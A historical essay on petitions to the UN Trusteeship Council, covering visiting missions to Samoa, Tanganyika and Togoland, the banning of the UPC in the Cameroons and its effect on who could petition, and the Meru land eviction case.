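The first mission began with a petition. In late 1946 New Zealand was negotiating the agreement that would turn its mandate over Western Samoa into a trusteeship. It sent a draft to the UN on 28 October and told its Samoan advisers about the terms two days later. One Samoan legislator complained that outsiders had divided Samoa in 1899 and handed it to New Zealand in 1919 without consulting the people, and that the same thing was happening again.

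The Samoan leaders replied on 18 November with the *Petition from Leaders and Representatives of Western Samoa* (United Nations, 1947). They wrote that the agreement was an improvement on the mandate but would bring them no nearer to self-government. They asked for self-government, with New Zealand as "Protector and Adviser", the role Britain played in the neighbouring kingdom of Tonga. They also wanted to discuss the division of the islands with Eastern Samoa, which the United States ruled. The signatories included 98 district representatives and the three Fautua, the highest-ranking chiefs, who were official advisers to the government.

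The General Assembly approved the trusteeship agreement on 13 December, before there was a Trusteeship Council to consider the petition. New Zealand still forwarded it, and when the Council took it up in April 1947, the New Zealand delegate, Sir Carl Berendsen, asked for an investigation in the territory. The members agreed unanimously and told the mission to stay long enough "to ascertain all the relevant facts", according to the United Nations text of its instructions. The United Nations record of the meeting mentions a cost of up to $50,000 for two months.

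The mission had three members, all men, because the later arrangement of two members from each side did not yet exist. Francis Sayre, the American president of the Trusteeship Council, led it. The others were Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Belgian Congo, and Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a Chilean senator. Felix Keesing, an anthropologist, advised them, and their secretary was Peter Anker, who had written the League's study of the mandates two years before.

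The members of the visiting mission to Samoa described their work in detail in their report to the United Nations (1947). They landed on 4 July and left on 28 August, with a short trip to Tonga in between to see how the government there worked. After two weeks of meetings in Apia, the capital, they spent ten days in the outlying districts, travelling by car, boat and canoe and on foot. They held public meetings in the main villages. They also saw many people privately, because some of the evidence was confidential.

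### Did the petitioners speak for Samoa?

The petition gave the impression that all Samoans agreed, and nearly every public meeting confirmed it. In private interviews, however, many Europeans and some Samoans told the mission that a large number of people, perhaps a majority, supported self-government as an aim but did not want it immediately. They feared that the leading families would start fighting each other if New Zealand withdrew too soon.

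The members considered why so few people said this in public. By custom, Samoan leaders settled disagreements among themselves and presented the result as unanimous, and those who had lost the argument did not then speak against it. Some witnesses also alleged political pressure from above. The clearest example was Falealili, a district of 2,600 people. Its three representatives had signed the petition, but when the mission visited, they joined other local leaders in asking for a period of education before self-government.

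The mission was also cautious about what private witnesses told it. Many of the Samoans among them had links with the administration, and some had become British subjects. The mission's members never agreed on how many people opposed immediate self-government, but they agreed that the opposition had little political weight and concerned only the timing.

A written petition or a hearing in New York could not easily have produced this evidence. The same three men from Falealili would have been among the signatories in either case. Private interviews protected witnesses from the trustee, as one would expect, but in Samoa they also let people disagree with their own chiefs.

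The visit affected what the mission found. Its members reported that the demand for immediate self-government had taken shape only after the UN announced the visit. Shortly before they arrived, people in most districts again began to wear the uniform of the Mau, the protest movement that had paralysed the administration between 1926 and 1936. In its account of this change of mood, the United Nations report quotes a spokesman who told the members, "There is no to-morrow, only to-day."

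The 1947 mission traced the demand to half a century of foreign rule, to the Samoans' resentment of racial distinctions, and to grievances against New Zealand that ranged from a village's poor water supply to the influenza epidemic of 1918. It did not conclude that agitators had invented the demand, whereas in 1928 the Mandates Commission, which had never been to Samoa, had blamed Samoan unrest on one man's propaganda. The mission thought some of the complaints rested on false rumours, but it partly blamed the administration even for these, because the administration did not need anyone's consent and so had often failed to explain its actions.

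### What changed in Samoa

The mission concluded that Samoans could not yet run a modern government without outside help, since few had secondary education and none had held a senior post. It still recommended a large transfer of power, arguing that people could learn to govern only by governing and that giving them too little power would be "worse than nothing".

The Samoan leaders had drawn up their own plan in July at the mission's request. New Zealand announced its reforms in Parliament in August, two days before the mission left the islands. The table compares the three sets of proposals.

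| Subject | Samoan leaders | UN mission | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The three Fautua as joint heads of state | A Council of State, made up of New Zealand's representative and the Fautua, as the supreme body | The same Council of State, but to advise New Zealand's representative |
| Legislature | 41 Samoans and 3 or 4 Europeans | A smaller body with an absolute Samoan majority | 14 Samoans, 5 Europeans and 6 officials, with New Zealand's representative presiding |
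| Veto | New Zealand may veto most laws, but Samoans may appeal to the UN | New Zealand may veto any law and reports each veto to the UN | New Zealand may disallow any law |
| Civil service | A board in Samoa to choose local people on merit | A commission in Samoa, including residents | An independent authority in Samoa |

The New Zealand plan gave Samoans 14 of the 25 ordinary votes in the legislature. It did not give them self-government, and it left out the appeal to the UN, the only Samoan proposal that would have put an outsider above the trustee. The leaders also wanted back the large estates that New Zealand had taken from Germany as war reparations. New Zealand offered to spend the profits on Samoa but not to return the land. The mission explained from the start that it could not address the division of the islands because it had no authority to deal with American territory.

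The reforms became law quickly. In a later UN debate, the American representative said that New Zealand's Samoa Amendment Act of 1947 had put most of the mission's substantial recommendations into effect.

It is harder to say how much of this the mission caused. New Zealand had been considering reforms before the mission arrived, and its Labour government had been on better terms with the Samoans since 1936. The mission departed from the usual order of events by telling both sides informally what it was thinking while it was still in Samoa. Its members calculated that the UN's formal decision on the petition would not come until late 1948 and that reform might have to wait another two years. Until then, the Samoan leaders would hesitate to accept any offer from New Zealand, in case the UN later recommended a better one.

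The mission's recommendations resembled New Zealand's plan, but each side had heard the other's ideas, so the resemblance cannot show who persuaded whom. The mission probably had most influence on the timing and on how far New Zealand was willing to go. It also gave the Samoan leaders an outside opinion to compare with the government's offer while they were still negotiating, which a resolution passed in New York a year later could not have done.

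The members did not expect a territory as small as Western Samoa to become fully independent in the foreseeable future. But its people voted for independence in a 1961 plebiscite, on which the United Nations published a report, and the territory became independent on 1 January 1962.

### Tanganyika, 1954: a timetable for self-government

The trustee in Samoa wanted the mission to come, but the mission that toured Ruanda-Urundi, Tanganyika and Somaliland between July and October 1954 met much more resistance from Britain. John Reid of New Zealand chaired it, and the other members were Mason Sears of the United States, Rikhi Jaipal of India and Rafael Eguizábal of El Salvador.

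All the members except Reid wanted a timetable for self-government in Tanganyika. They believed that the territory could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years, possibly much sooner, and that a date would give the administration and the inhabitants a goal to plan for. Reid and Sears both came from states that administered trust territories, so the disagreement was not between administering and non-administering states.

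Britain rejected the idea, arguing that the pace had to depend on how the territory developed, which nobody could predict so far ahead. There was some sense in this, since any date chosen in 1954 would have been a guess. But a fixed date was clearly possible if a trustee was willing to accept one. The tour the mission had just finished included Somaliland, whose trusteeship agreement required Italy to give it independence after ten years.

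Julius Nyerere spoke to the Trusteeship Council on 7 March 1955, during the session in which it examined the mission's report. He led the Tanganyika African National Union, which he and others had founded the previous July, weeks before the mission reached the territory. Britain was then introducing a legislature in which Africans, Asians and Europeans had equal numbers of seats outside the government benches, although Africans made up the overwhelming majority of the population. Nyerere wanted elections, and he wanted the UN and Britain to state that Tanganyika would develop as a primarily African country.

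The mission's report had made Nyerere's case easier to argue. Without it, the Council would have had to weigh the word of a 32-year-old schoolteacher from a new party against that of the British government. The report added the opinion of three diplomats who had toured the territory and thought self-government was possible within a generation, and Nyerere could show the Council that Africans were organising to demand it.

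Britain refused to accept the timetable as a target, but by the late 1950s the Trusteeship Council's yearly review of most territories included conclusions on intermediate and final dates for self-government. Tanganyika became independent on 9 December 1961, seven years after the visit and thirteen years sooner than the shorter of the majority's two estimates.

### Togoland, 1955: more than 200,000 messages

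The mission that France had argued about reached the two Togolands in August 1955. S. K. Banerji of India led it, and the other members came from Australia, Syria and the United States. They spent 16 days in British Togoland, 19 in French Togoland and 10 in the neighbouring Gold Coast, which many people in the British territory wanted to join.

During the visit, people gave the mission's four members more than 200,000 written communications. Most were slogans or short statements in favour of one of the political choices, such as joining the Gold Coast or uniting the two Togolands. If the members had divided the messages among themselves and each read one a minute for eight hours a day, they would have needed 104 days to read them all, while the whole mission lasted 55 days.

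The rules let the mission decide what to do with such papers. It could send a communication to the Secretary-General, who would circulate it as a petition, or keep it as information for its own use. The members passed on fewer than 100, so fewer than one message in 2,000 entered the UN's petition system. People who handed a letter to a UN representative may well have thought they had petitioned the UN, but the Council neither examined most of the letters as petitions nor answered them.

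This was a reasonable decision for the slogans. The number of messages is a poor measure of public opinion, because a well-organised party can collect thousands from its supporters while its opponents write nothing. A vote is a better measure. In December 1955, after considering the mission's special report, the General Assembly recommended a plebiscite in British Togoland under UN supervision, and the territory voted the following May.

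There was no plebiscite on unification in French Togoland at that time. The mission's special report contained conclusions about both territories, but when the Trusteeship Council discussed it in November, the French delegation said that France was not a trustee directly concerned, even though France had agreed to the visit and the mission had spent more time in its territory than in the British one.

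The sorting may also have missed some personal complaints. Of the packaged communications from French Cameroons, about 1.5 per cent had turned out to deserve individual examination. The same proportion in Togoland would have been about 3,000 communications. The comparison is rough, because France had dissolved the main opposition movement in its part of the Cameroons and people there had more to complain about. But even at a tenth of that rate, there would have been about 300 petitions, three times as many as the mission passed on.

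## Standing: who could speak for the inhabitants

Standing means being recognized as entitled to complain or to speak for others. People who wrote to the League and the UN made three easily confused kinds of claim: "I was wronged", "we were wronged" and "I speak for this people". Each needs different evidence, and a petitioner may be able to prove one but not the others.

Kwam Ignace, a planter at Loum in French Cameroons, made the simplest claim. He wrote to the chairman of a visiting mission about property he had lost in the disturbances of May 1955, and a United Nations paper lists his letter among other claims for such losses. To judge the claim, the Trusteeship Council needed to know who he was, what he had lost and who was responsible, but did not need to know his politics or how many people agreed with him.

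A group that complains of a wrong also has to show that its members shared the harm and agreed to the complaint. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from 25 May 1955 Local Committee* (1955) begins with an attendance record listing twelve people, only four of whom belonged to local committees. The others came from higher bodies of the same political party. The record is good evidence that a meeting took place, but it is weaker evidence of what local people thought.

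The claim to speak for a people is the hardest to prove. An election would be the best evidence, but few mandates or trust territories had held one that settled the matter. Petitioners instead offered signatures, membership figures or customary office. The Mandates Commission remained unpersuaded in 1928 even by the signatures of nearly every male taxpayer in Samoa. The 1947 visiting mission's private interviews were a better test than such evidence.

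### Inhabitants, exiles and outsiders

Under the League, inhabitants had to petition through the trustee but other petitioners did not, so the procedure depended on what "inhabitant" meant. The definition was uncertain enough that the League opened a file on it in 1928, which is listed in its archive inventory, *Petitions procedure*. The case of Olaf Nelson, the Samoan-born critic whom New Zealand had deported, illustrates the problem with defining inhabitants by residence, since a trustee could then turn a critic into an outsider by expelling him.

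Humanitarian societies were outsiders. They risked little by complaining, but they made none of the three claims, since they reported what other people had told them. They mattered most when the victims could not write for themselves. In October 1955 the Women's International Democratic Federation told the UN that Marthe Bahida, a prisoner in French Cameroons, had been beaten with clubs and burnt with a hot iron. *African Activists in Independence-Era United Nations Trust Territories* (Terretta 2013) describes the strong alliance that activists in Cameroon and Tanganyika had with another outside body, the International League for the Rights of Man.

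The UN let anyone petition in writing, but residence became an issue again when people asked to speak. In 1958 Britain argued that the Trusteeship Council should be cautious about hearing non-residents, because the inhabitants had good ways to make their views known. Australia questioned the wisdom of hearing "a stream of petitioners" who lived close to UN headquarters. According to the United Nations record of practice, the French delegate suggested asking whether petitioners were "qualified to speak and had something to tell the Council". This was a better test than residence, since a recent exile may know more about a village than a resident who has never left the capital. The Council granted the hearing without opposition. When Britain raised the point again in early 1959, over a hearing on Tanganyika, the vote was seven to none, with seven abstentions.

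Lawyers had less success in obtaining hearings. According to the United Nations record for those years, the Council refused in 1955 to hear a non-resident lawyer for an organisation in British Togoland, and the majority pointed out that the Fourth Committee had not granted a similar request. Although the lawyer could not have testified to what had happened in Togoland, he needed only proof of his appointment to argue the organisation's case.

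### Letters in identical words

Mass petitions are weak evidence of facts, because repeating one account does not corroborate it. In early 1957 several women in the Bafang district of French Cameroons wrote that the French were giving schoolchildren injections that weakened their minds or drove them mad. In *A Miscarriage of Revolution*, Terretta (2007) treats these letters as evidence of a rumour and of how little the women trusted French medicine. The letters do not show that several witnesses had independently seen the same thing.

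Identical letters have value as evidence of opinion, because people who cannot write need someone else's words, and a thumb-print under a standard text can still express what the signatory thinks. But it is difficult to check that the signatories exist and that nobody forced them to sign.

The UN usually responded to such letters by merging them, which could hide a personal complaint among political ones. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Fifty-three petitions containing complaints relating to various repressive measures* (1958) combines protests from five regions of French Cameroons. According to Terretta, three of the fifty-three mentioned miscarriages at a particular hospital in Bafang. An investigator could have visited that hospital, whatever the Council thought of the other fifty.

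### France bans a party that petitions

The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), founded in 1948, wanted independence and the reunification of the French and British Cameroons. By 1955 it had some 500 local committees. It also had a women's organisation, the Union démocratique des femmes camerounaises (UDEFEC), and a youth organisation. All of them petitioned the UN.

On 17 March 1955, before the Union des Populations du Cameroun was banned, its chairman wrote to the Secretary-General to protest against "intensified persecution" of independence movements by the judicial authorities. The UN circulated his letter two weeks later as the Trusteeship Council's *Petition from the Chairman of the "Union des Populations du Cameroun"* (1955).

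In May 1955 the UPC and its allies publicly demanded independence by 1956. Terretta writes that nationalists then attacked government buildings in three towns, blocked roads and attacked European merchants, and that the administration retaliated violently and made many arrests. On 13 July the High Commissioner, Roland Pré, banned the UPC and its women's and youth organisations under a decree against parties linked to paramilitary groups. The UPC replied that such a ban was illegal in a trust territory. Most of its leaders fled to Kumba, in British Cameroons, while its secretary-general, Ruben Um Nyobé, hid in the forests of his home region.

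A visiting mission toured the territory that autumn and refused papers sent through the banned organisations. It was less strict about individual petitioners than France later became, because it objected only to how the papers were sent. But a villager who had given a letter to the local committee had no way of knowing that the mission would refuse it.

### The debate of February 1956

The three banned organisations then asked to speak to the Trusteeship Council. So did a legal organisation, the Ngondo, which was the traditional assembly of the Douala people. UN Trusteeship Council (1956) records both sides of the debate.

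The French delegate, Bargues, said that people who could speak to a visiting mission at home had no reason to make a long and expensive journey to New York. He applied this argument only to the Ngondo, and promised to abstain on its request. His case against the parties was legal:

1. Article 4 of the trusteeship agreement made France responsible for public order in the territory.
2. The law there, as in France itself, allowed political groups to operate unless they threatened public order or the security of the state.
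3. The three organisations had disturbed public order, so France had lawfully dissolved them.
4. The petitioners were asking to speak as representatives of bodies that no longer existed in law, so the Council could not hear them.

He added that France would regard a hearing as direct interference in its administration. Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium, who had visited Samoa with the 1947 mission, supported him. Ryckmans thought good government would become impossible if people whom the authorities had barred from politics at home could take part in it at the UN. Australia's delegate, Walker, called a hearing a privilege and a form of public recognition.

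The Indian delegate, Lall, did not dispute that France could make laws, but argued that a government that accepted trusteeship also accepted limits on its authority, including the right of petition. He added that a colonial government and a self-governing country see subversion differently, so an organisation banned by a colonial government might still represent the population. He believed that groups in the territory, including the banned ones, had sent about 220 written petitions. The Soviet delegate, Grubyakov, said that France was one of the parties to the dispute and that the Council had to hear the other. Guatemala and Burma denied that granting a hearing would imply criticism of France.

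Asha of Syria reasoned that if the only legal obstacle was that the parties no longer existed, the Council could still hear the same people in another capacity.

The Council refused the three organisations by seven votes to five. The five votes for the organisations came from the delegates who had spoken in their favour, all from states that ran no trust territory. Six of the seven trustees on the Council had spoken against them. The American delegate, Gerig, differed from the others in arguing that the three cases were in a sense still before the courts. The United Nations record lists no refusal of the Ngondo.

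The Fourth Committee had taken the opposite view a few months earlier. It decided to hear members of the UPC at the General Assembly's session of late 1955, as a speaker reminded the UN Trusteeship Council in 1956. The party's legal status in French Cameroons was the same when each body made its decision, but the administering powers had a far smaller share of the votes in the Fourth Committee than in the Council.

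### From refused hearings to unexamined letters

In the February 1956 debate, France's supporters relied heavily on the fact that the parties could still petition in writing. Ryckmans stressed that he did not dispute the Council's right to study written petitions, and noted that France objected only to the hearing. Walker said that the Council already had many written statements from the organisations, and that France had undertaken to give it every opportunity to examine the circumstances of the ban.

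Written petitions soon lost some of their value too. During the same session, the Standing Committee on Petitions considered how to answer letters from bodies that France had dissolved. Belgium proposed omitting the usual references to the petitioners and simply noting the trustee's observations, and the Committee agreed by four votes to two. It still made a recommendation on each petition, but the recommendations no longer addressed the people who had sent them.

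By early 1958 France was refusing to comment at all, telling the Council that it could not consider a document from a banned organisation "or by a person claiming to belong to" one. This was stricter than its earlier position on hearings. According to the United Nations record, Bargues had told the Fourth Committee that he would not have objected to one petitioner, Ngue Ngue, as an individual. He opposed the request because Ngue Ngue wanted to speak for an association and for other people, some of them members of dissolved organisations. Under the later rule, someone who petitioned about his burnt-down house could lose the right to an answer by saying that he belonged to a banned party.

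Britain banned the UPC in its part of the Cameroons at the start of June 1957. It told the UN Trusteeship Council that the party had been interfering with good government, partly by threatening violence. According to petitions in a United Nations document, the authorities seized the party's leaders at dawn on 3 June and ransacked its offices. On 17 December Britain announced that it would not recognise or comment on petitions from the UPC or its affiliates dated after 30 May, which excluded all the party's complaints about the 3 June arrests.

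As a result, 82 petitions on the agenda of the Council's early 1958 session went unexamined, and another 28 were only partly examined. Of the 82, 40 concerned British Cameroons, 21 French Cameroons and 21 both. The Council made the refusal public by reporting the facts to the General Assembly, but the same thing happened the next year. After a French note of 3 July 1959, the Standing Committee set aside 59 of the 956 petitions on its agenda, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examen des pétitions* (1959). The Soviet delegate said that both the Committee and the Council should have examined them anyway.

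### Who the petitioners were

Bargues spoke of three subversive parties. Meredith Terretta gives a fuller picture of the petitioners, drawing on the petitions, French, British and Cameroonian archives, and interviews with survivors. Women of UDEFEC sent over a thousand of the petitions, which Terretta considers one of the largest collections of political documents by ordinary African women.

Many of these women were traders or farmers, and they wrote about their work and families as well as independence. In 1949 the UPC's women's committee asked that seamstresses be allowed to work at home without a licence and that women be free to grow coffee. In April 1955 Anne Langue, a widowed trader with six children, complained that the authorities had impounded her goods and imprisoned her clerk for forgetting a licence. Poline Matachange, a farmer, wrote in 1958 after many men had gone into hiding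 or prison: "We women of Kamerun want to have back our husbands."

All three claims at the start of this section appear in these letters, often on the same page. Gertrude Omog, a UDEFEC leader, alleged in June 1955 that French police officers had tortured women in custody, including the mother of a baby. Two years later the UN Trusteeship Council answered her, party committees and Cameroonian students in Toulouse in a single resolution. Investigating an allegation of torture requires a doctor, a list of prisoners and the names of the officers on duty, whatever one thinks of the UPC's programme.

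The party did organise much of this writing. In March 1955 it opened a school in Douala that took about thirty students at a time, and its graduates helped teach the local committees how to petition. A trustee could reasonably suspect a campaign, but people who had been taught to petition could still have real grievances. Whether Langue's goods were in a government store, for example, was a question of fact regardless of any campaign.

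The UPC's claim to speak for the whole country is more doubtful. By 1955, French officials estimated that the nationalist organisations had about 100,000 members and sympathisers, far more than any other party, in a population of about three million. This made the UPC a serious candidate to represent the Cameroons, but it had rivals. The Ngondo spoke for the Douala. Another party, Évolution sociale camerounaise, also petitioned the UN, though Terretta notes that it was founded with French support to counter the UPC. *Two petitions concerning the Cameroons under French Administration* (United Nations, 1957) accuses UPC members of murder, kidnapping, arson and looting.

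Ryckmans had warned in 1956 that a hearing gives only one side, while people with different views, perhaps much more representative ones, stay at home. He was right about the danger, but he wanted to hear nobody, when the Council could have heard the Ngondo, the UPC and the UPC's accusers in turn and questioned them all. An election would have been better still, but the UPC could not take part in one after the ban. Terretta concludes that its supporters came to use petitions as a substitute for voting.

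Some of the gravest allegations remain unproved. Several petitions from 1957 and 1958 accuse soldiers under French command of mass rape, and Terretta found no archival or oral source that could confirm the accusations. The evidence of general repression is stronger. The France Cameroon Commission, a joint historical inquiry by the two countries, acknowledges that the French army and soldiers under its command committed violence against both fighters and civilians. Although this does not make every petition true, it does mean that the Council had good reason to want them examined while witnesses were still available.

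### Can a trustee decide who may complain about it?

France had a real interest in keeping the UN from legitimising the UPC, whose supporters had attacked people and buildings. A public appearance in New York is a kind of recognition, and the party's victims would have had good reason to resent it. The UN also had no police force and had to leave public order to France.

These are reasons to let a trustee ban an organisation, but not to let the ban decide what the supervisor may examine. If it does, a government can dispose of a complaint by outlawing whoever makes it, and the harsher the government, the fewer lawful complainants it will have. The UPC, for example, complained of persecution in a letter of March 1955 and was banned within four months. The violence in between may have justified the ban, but the Council needed to find that out for itself, and it could not do so if it treated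 the ban as settling the question.

The petitioner's membership of a banned party has no bearing on the claim "I was wronged", except perhaps as a reason to check the evidence carefully. To test the claim "we were wronged", the Council could have asked who had been at the meeting and what they had seen. Violence is relevant to the claim "I speak for this people", because a group that intimidates its neighbours may only appear to represent them. Even then, the supervisor should hear from the neighbours before judging, and should treat the trustee as one witness among several.

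The trustees' refusal to comment did not have to stop the examination either. The International Court of Justice had treated South Africa's refusal to comment as a reason to allow hearings on South West Africa. The Charter required the Council to consult the trustee, but inviting comment is a form of consultation, and a government that declines has had its chance to reply. By leaving the petitions unexamined, the Council let the trustee avoid an examination by staying silent, which an answer might not have achieved.

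### Reprisals, translation and travel

Petitioners could put themselves in danger by proving their standing. A committee that wanted to show it had really met had to name the people who came, and the trustee received a copy of the petition. The Secretary-General's switch to answering individual signatories may have helped more replies arrive, but it also meant that the UN sent letters, by name, to people who had signed on behalf of a banned party.

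Reprisals for petitioning are hard to distinguish from reprisals for other political activity. In 1954 and 1955, according to Terretta, police searched the stalls of UPC and UDEFEC members on the pretext of checking licences, and officials kept them waiting for identity cards and trading permits. A petition sent from Paris, which the United Nations circulated in 1955, alleges that the administration burnt down hundreds of huts belonging to active members. Neither source shows that anyone suffered specifically for writing to the UN. But petitioners evidently thought they might, since Thérèse Mewa and other young women hid petitions under their dresses and carried them across the border to post in British territory.

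Language was another obstacle. The UN translated petitions between French and English, but a farmer who could write neither had to find someone who could. Many petitions of the late 1950s were written on scraps of paper and signed with thumbprints. The writer was probably often a member of the local party committee. If so, refusing letters from party members did the most harm to people who could not write their own.

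The journey to New York excluded far more people, and its cost continued to distort hearings long after the Cameroons became independent. In *Decolonizing One Petition at the Time*, Scartozzi (2017) studied the Fourth Committee's hearings on the remaining non-self-governing territories, where petitioners still had to appear in person. Most inhabitants could not pay for the trip. Many of the speakers represented associations already based in the United States, and several told him that member states had given them money, which he regards as a conflict of interest. The Committee could have dealt with part of the problem by asking all speakers where the money for their tickets came from.

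## Redress: what petitioners obtained

A petitioner could obtain a reply, publicity, a change of policy or repair of the wrong. A reply is the supervisor's answer after somebody has examined the complaint. Publicity means that people outside the territory learn about the complaint. A change of policy alters a law or practice for the future, which may help other people but not the petitioner. Repair, the only one of the four that is redress in the strict sense, makes good the particular wrong, as when the trustee gives back land, frees a prisoner or pays for a burnt house.

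Petitioners obtained replies, publicity and policy changes in no fixed order. Olaf Nelson received a reply and a good deal of publicity in 1928 but remained in exile. In 1947, New Zealand changed its policy before the UN had formally answered the Samoan leaders.

The Mandates Commission received more than 3,000 petitions, and few of them won redress. Petitioners could fail to obtain it even when the Commission clearly found in their favour. In 1928 the Commission agreed that the Bahais of Baghdad had suffered a denial of justice, but they never got their houses back.

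The UN's figures do not allow a similar judgement, because they count petitions examined and resolutions passed rather than redress such as fines repaid or huts rebuilt. Between April and June 1960, for example, the Trusteeship Council passed 80 resolutions that dealt with 448 petitions, according to the United Nations record of practice. A resolution urging a trustee to pay compensation counted the same as one referring the petitioner to the trustee's explanation. The United Nations pamphlet of 1953 acknowledged that the effect of trusteeship on the territories "defies any exact judgment".

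### Petitions that lapsed at independence

After French Cameroons became independent on 1 January 1960, the Trusteeship Council closed all the petitions and communications still pending from the territory. According to the United Nations record, it decided that 95 specific petitions, 1,948 general petitions and 15 other communications on general problems called for no further action.

This probably did little harm in the case of many general petitions, because people who had asked for independence now had it, although those who also wanted the French and British Cameroons reunited were still waiting. But independence did not by itself resolve the specific petitions, such as requests to return confiscated goods or establish who had beaten a prisoner.

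The Council had a legal reason to stop. Its authority over the territory had ended with the trusteeship agreement, and the new state had not committed the acts petitioners complained about. But France had been the trustee when most of these petitions were written, and it still had a seat on the Council. The members could have asked France for its remaining observations and published them, even if they no longer had the authority to make recommendations about Cameroon.

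French Togoland's open petitions lapsed in the same way that spring. The Council later dropped the petitions from Tanganyika and British Cameroons and passed those from Ruanda-Urundi to the Fourth Committee. Delays therefore hurt petitioners more as independence approached. Nothing in the record proves that a trustee deliberately delayed until petitions lapsed, but a trustee that did so would have avoided having to answer them.

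### The Meru lose two farms

The Meru land case is a good test of what a strong petition could achieve, because the petitioners made a concrete demand and reached both the Trusteeship Council and the General Assembly. The Meru lived on the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika and numbered about 38,000 by both their own count and Britain's. German colonists had taken much of the land below them before the First World War. In 1929 and 1930 the Meru bought back two of the farms, 5,800 acres in all, at Ngare Nanyuki.

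In 1947 a judge, Mark Wilson, proposed rearranging the land around Meru and Kilimanjaro. The government adopted most of his plan, which would turn 130,000 acres, including the two Meru farms, into a single block for European ranchers. Officials argued that this would make cattle disease easier to control. They also assumed that Africans could not ranch to European standards.

*Meru* (1953), a letter in the CIA's files by an unnamed observer in the district, gives the terms of the exchange. The Meru would receive 11,000 acres that the government had acquired from Europeans and another 18,000 acres at Kingori, a few miles from the farms. The government piped water to Kingori, built cattle dips there, and offered the families transport, food, temporary huts, a year without taxes and £14,000 in compensation.

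This was generous on paper, but most of the families refused to go. Kirilo Japhet, the secretary of the Meru Citizens' Union, later told the UN that Kingori had no river and was full of tsetse flies, and that the Meru had always kept it in reserve for themselves. The observer, who had toured both areas, could see little difference between them, though only with "lay eyes". According to the same letter, the local district officers had opposed the scheme.

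The Citizens' Union petitioned the Trusteeship Council in August 1951 to stop the move, but the government went ahead. It passed a special ordinance that let it remove people by force. Between 17 November and 12 December its officers cleared the farms, destroyed almost 500 huts and impounded the livestock.

Britain sent its written reply to the petition on 22 December, ten days after the clearance ended. In the United Nations' *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika* (1951), Britain argued that the petitioners could speak at most for the people around Ngare Nanyuki, not for the tribe. It also said that 350 taxpayers and their families had to move, whereas the petitioners had put the number at 3,000 families. The pending petition had not obliged Britain to delay the eviction. By the time the Council first discussed the case, on 30 June 1952, a request to prevent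 the eviction had become a request to reverse it, which is much harder to grant.

### Five votes on the Meru petition

Japhet and the Union's lawyer, Earle Seaton, travelled to New York and spoke to the Council and, that autumn, to the Fourth Committee. UN bodies voted on the case five times in a year.

| Body and date | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship Council, July 1952 | Regret the eviction, compensate generously, seek consent in future | 8, 1, 2 | Adopted |
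| Fourth Committee, December 1952 | Return the land immediately, compensate, suspend plans that need forced evictions | 32, 17, 3 | Sent to the Assembly |
| General Assembly, 21 December 1952 | The same | 28, 20, 10 | Failed: two-thirds needed |
| General Assembly, 21 December 1952 | Regret the eviction, hold talks, consider an experimental farm on part of the land | 21, 21, 16 | Failed |
| Trusteeship Council, July 1953 | Take note of a new statement by Japhet | 6, 0, 4 | Adopted |

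The Council's resolution of July 1952, which Hansard (1952) prints in full, regretted that Britain had moved people by force and said that in future schemes African communities should not have to leave their land without "a clear expression of their collective consent". But it accepted that the plan benefited most Africans in the area. It urged Britain to intensify its "educational campaign to convince the Meru people" that moving was a good idea, and did not ask Britain to return the farms.

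In the House of Commons, the Labour member Fenner Brockway called the resolution a "scarcely veiled rebuke" and asked the Colonial Secretary to talk to the Meru (Hansard, 1952). The Governor of Tanganyika told the legislature that nothing in the resolution conflicted with what his government was already doing. The Council had drafted the resolution loosely enough to allow both readings.

The Fourth Committee questioned Japhet for most of a morning. The exchange, recorded in the United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952), is a fair example of what a hearing could clear up. Japhet had been saying that the Meru had lost 78,000 acres, while the government put the figure at 5,800. When the New Zealand delegate questioned him, he explained that he meant the whole Northern Meru Reserve, of which the two farms were a small part. He also estimated that only about a quarter of the 3,000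 people removed had lived on the farms. Part of the gap therefore came from the two sides measuring different things, though the observer's letter treats the Meru figures as plain falsehoods. Britain's own delegate, Mathieson, said that the petitioners' answers had been "largely accurate".

Other claims stayed unresolved. According to the letter, Japhet told the Committee that sixty-four people had died because of the eviction, and the observer denied this. The UN sent nobody to investigate. A visiting mission had left Tanganyika in September 1951, about two months before the clearance began, and the next did not arrive until 1954.

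Delegates also asked why the Meru had not gone to court. Japhet replied that the new ordinance had left the judges nothing to decide. By contrast, he said, the only European owner who had been living on a farm that went to Africans got her compensation from the High Court in Dar es Salaam.

Mathieson defended the scheme by arguing that land should go to whoever could make it produce the most, and that this depended on "money and skill, not numbers". He pointed out that the scheme took more land from Europeans than from Africans, and that the Council had also rejected a European farmer's petition. These were serious points, but they did not explain why the skill had to be European, when some Meru nearby were growing coffee as well as their white neighbours did.

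### A strong resolution or a weak one

The Fourth Committee voted to ask Britain to return the land, as Hansard (1952) confirms. At least one Meru leader celebrated, and refused to believe a missionary's wife when she told him that the Assembly still had to vote.

On 21 December the British delegate, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Assembly that it could adopt the draft but that Britain had no obligation to obey it. "If it is adopted, it will not be implemented," he said (United Nations, *Plenary Meeting*, 1952). He compared the eviction to the Gold Coast, where African ministers were forcing farmers to cut down diseased cocoa trees for the good of the whole industry. The comparison supports his point that governments sometimes override individuals, but it is weaker as a defence of this eviction, since nobody was giving the cocoa farms to someone else.

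Seven states, among them Canada, Sweden and Uruguay, proposed a milder text that Britain promised not to vote against. Sweden's delegate thought it wrong to adopt a resolution that would exist only on paper. She also said the two sides' accounts contradicted each other almost completely, and delegates in New York could not judge between them. Guatemala's delegate preferred no resolution to a mild one, because he or she thought a mild one would endorse the eviction, while passing none would leave the question open for another year.

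Neither draft won the required two-thirds majority. Delegates had already rejected the milder draft's paragraph on compensation in a separate vote, and most of the states that wanted the land returned to the Meru had voted against it. The Dutch delegate complained that these states had left the Meru with nothing.

He was right about that afternoon, but the loss was smaller than he made it sound. The Council had already asked for generous compensation in July, and money was not the obstacle, since according to the observer only one Meru ever claimed any. The real loss was Lloyd's promise that, if the milder text passed, Britain would consider the experimental farm and report back on what it had done. Guatemala's gamble would have succeeded only if a later Assembly had produced more votes and Britain had then given way. In July 1953 Japhet returned to the Trusteeship Council and told it that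 the Meru did not want to copy the methods of "some Africans in Kenya", where the Mau Mau revolt was under way. "I would like you to tell me what to tell my people," he said. The Council took note of his statement.

### What changed on Mount Meru

Britain did not return the land. In August 1953 Europeans still held the farms, and Japhet was planning another trip to New York.

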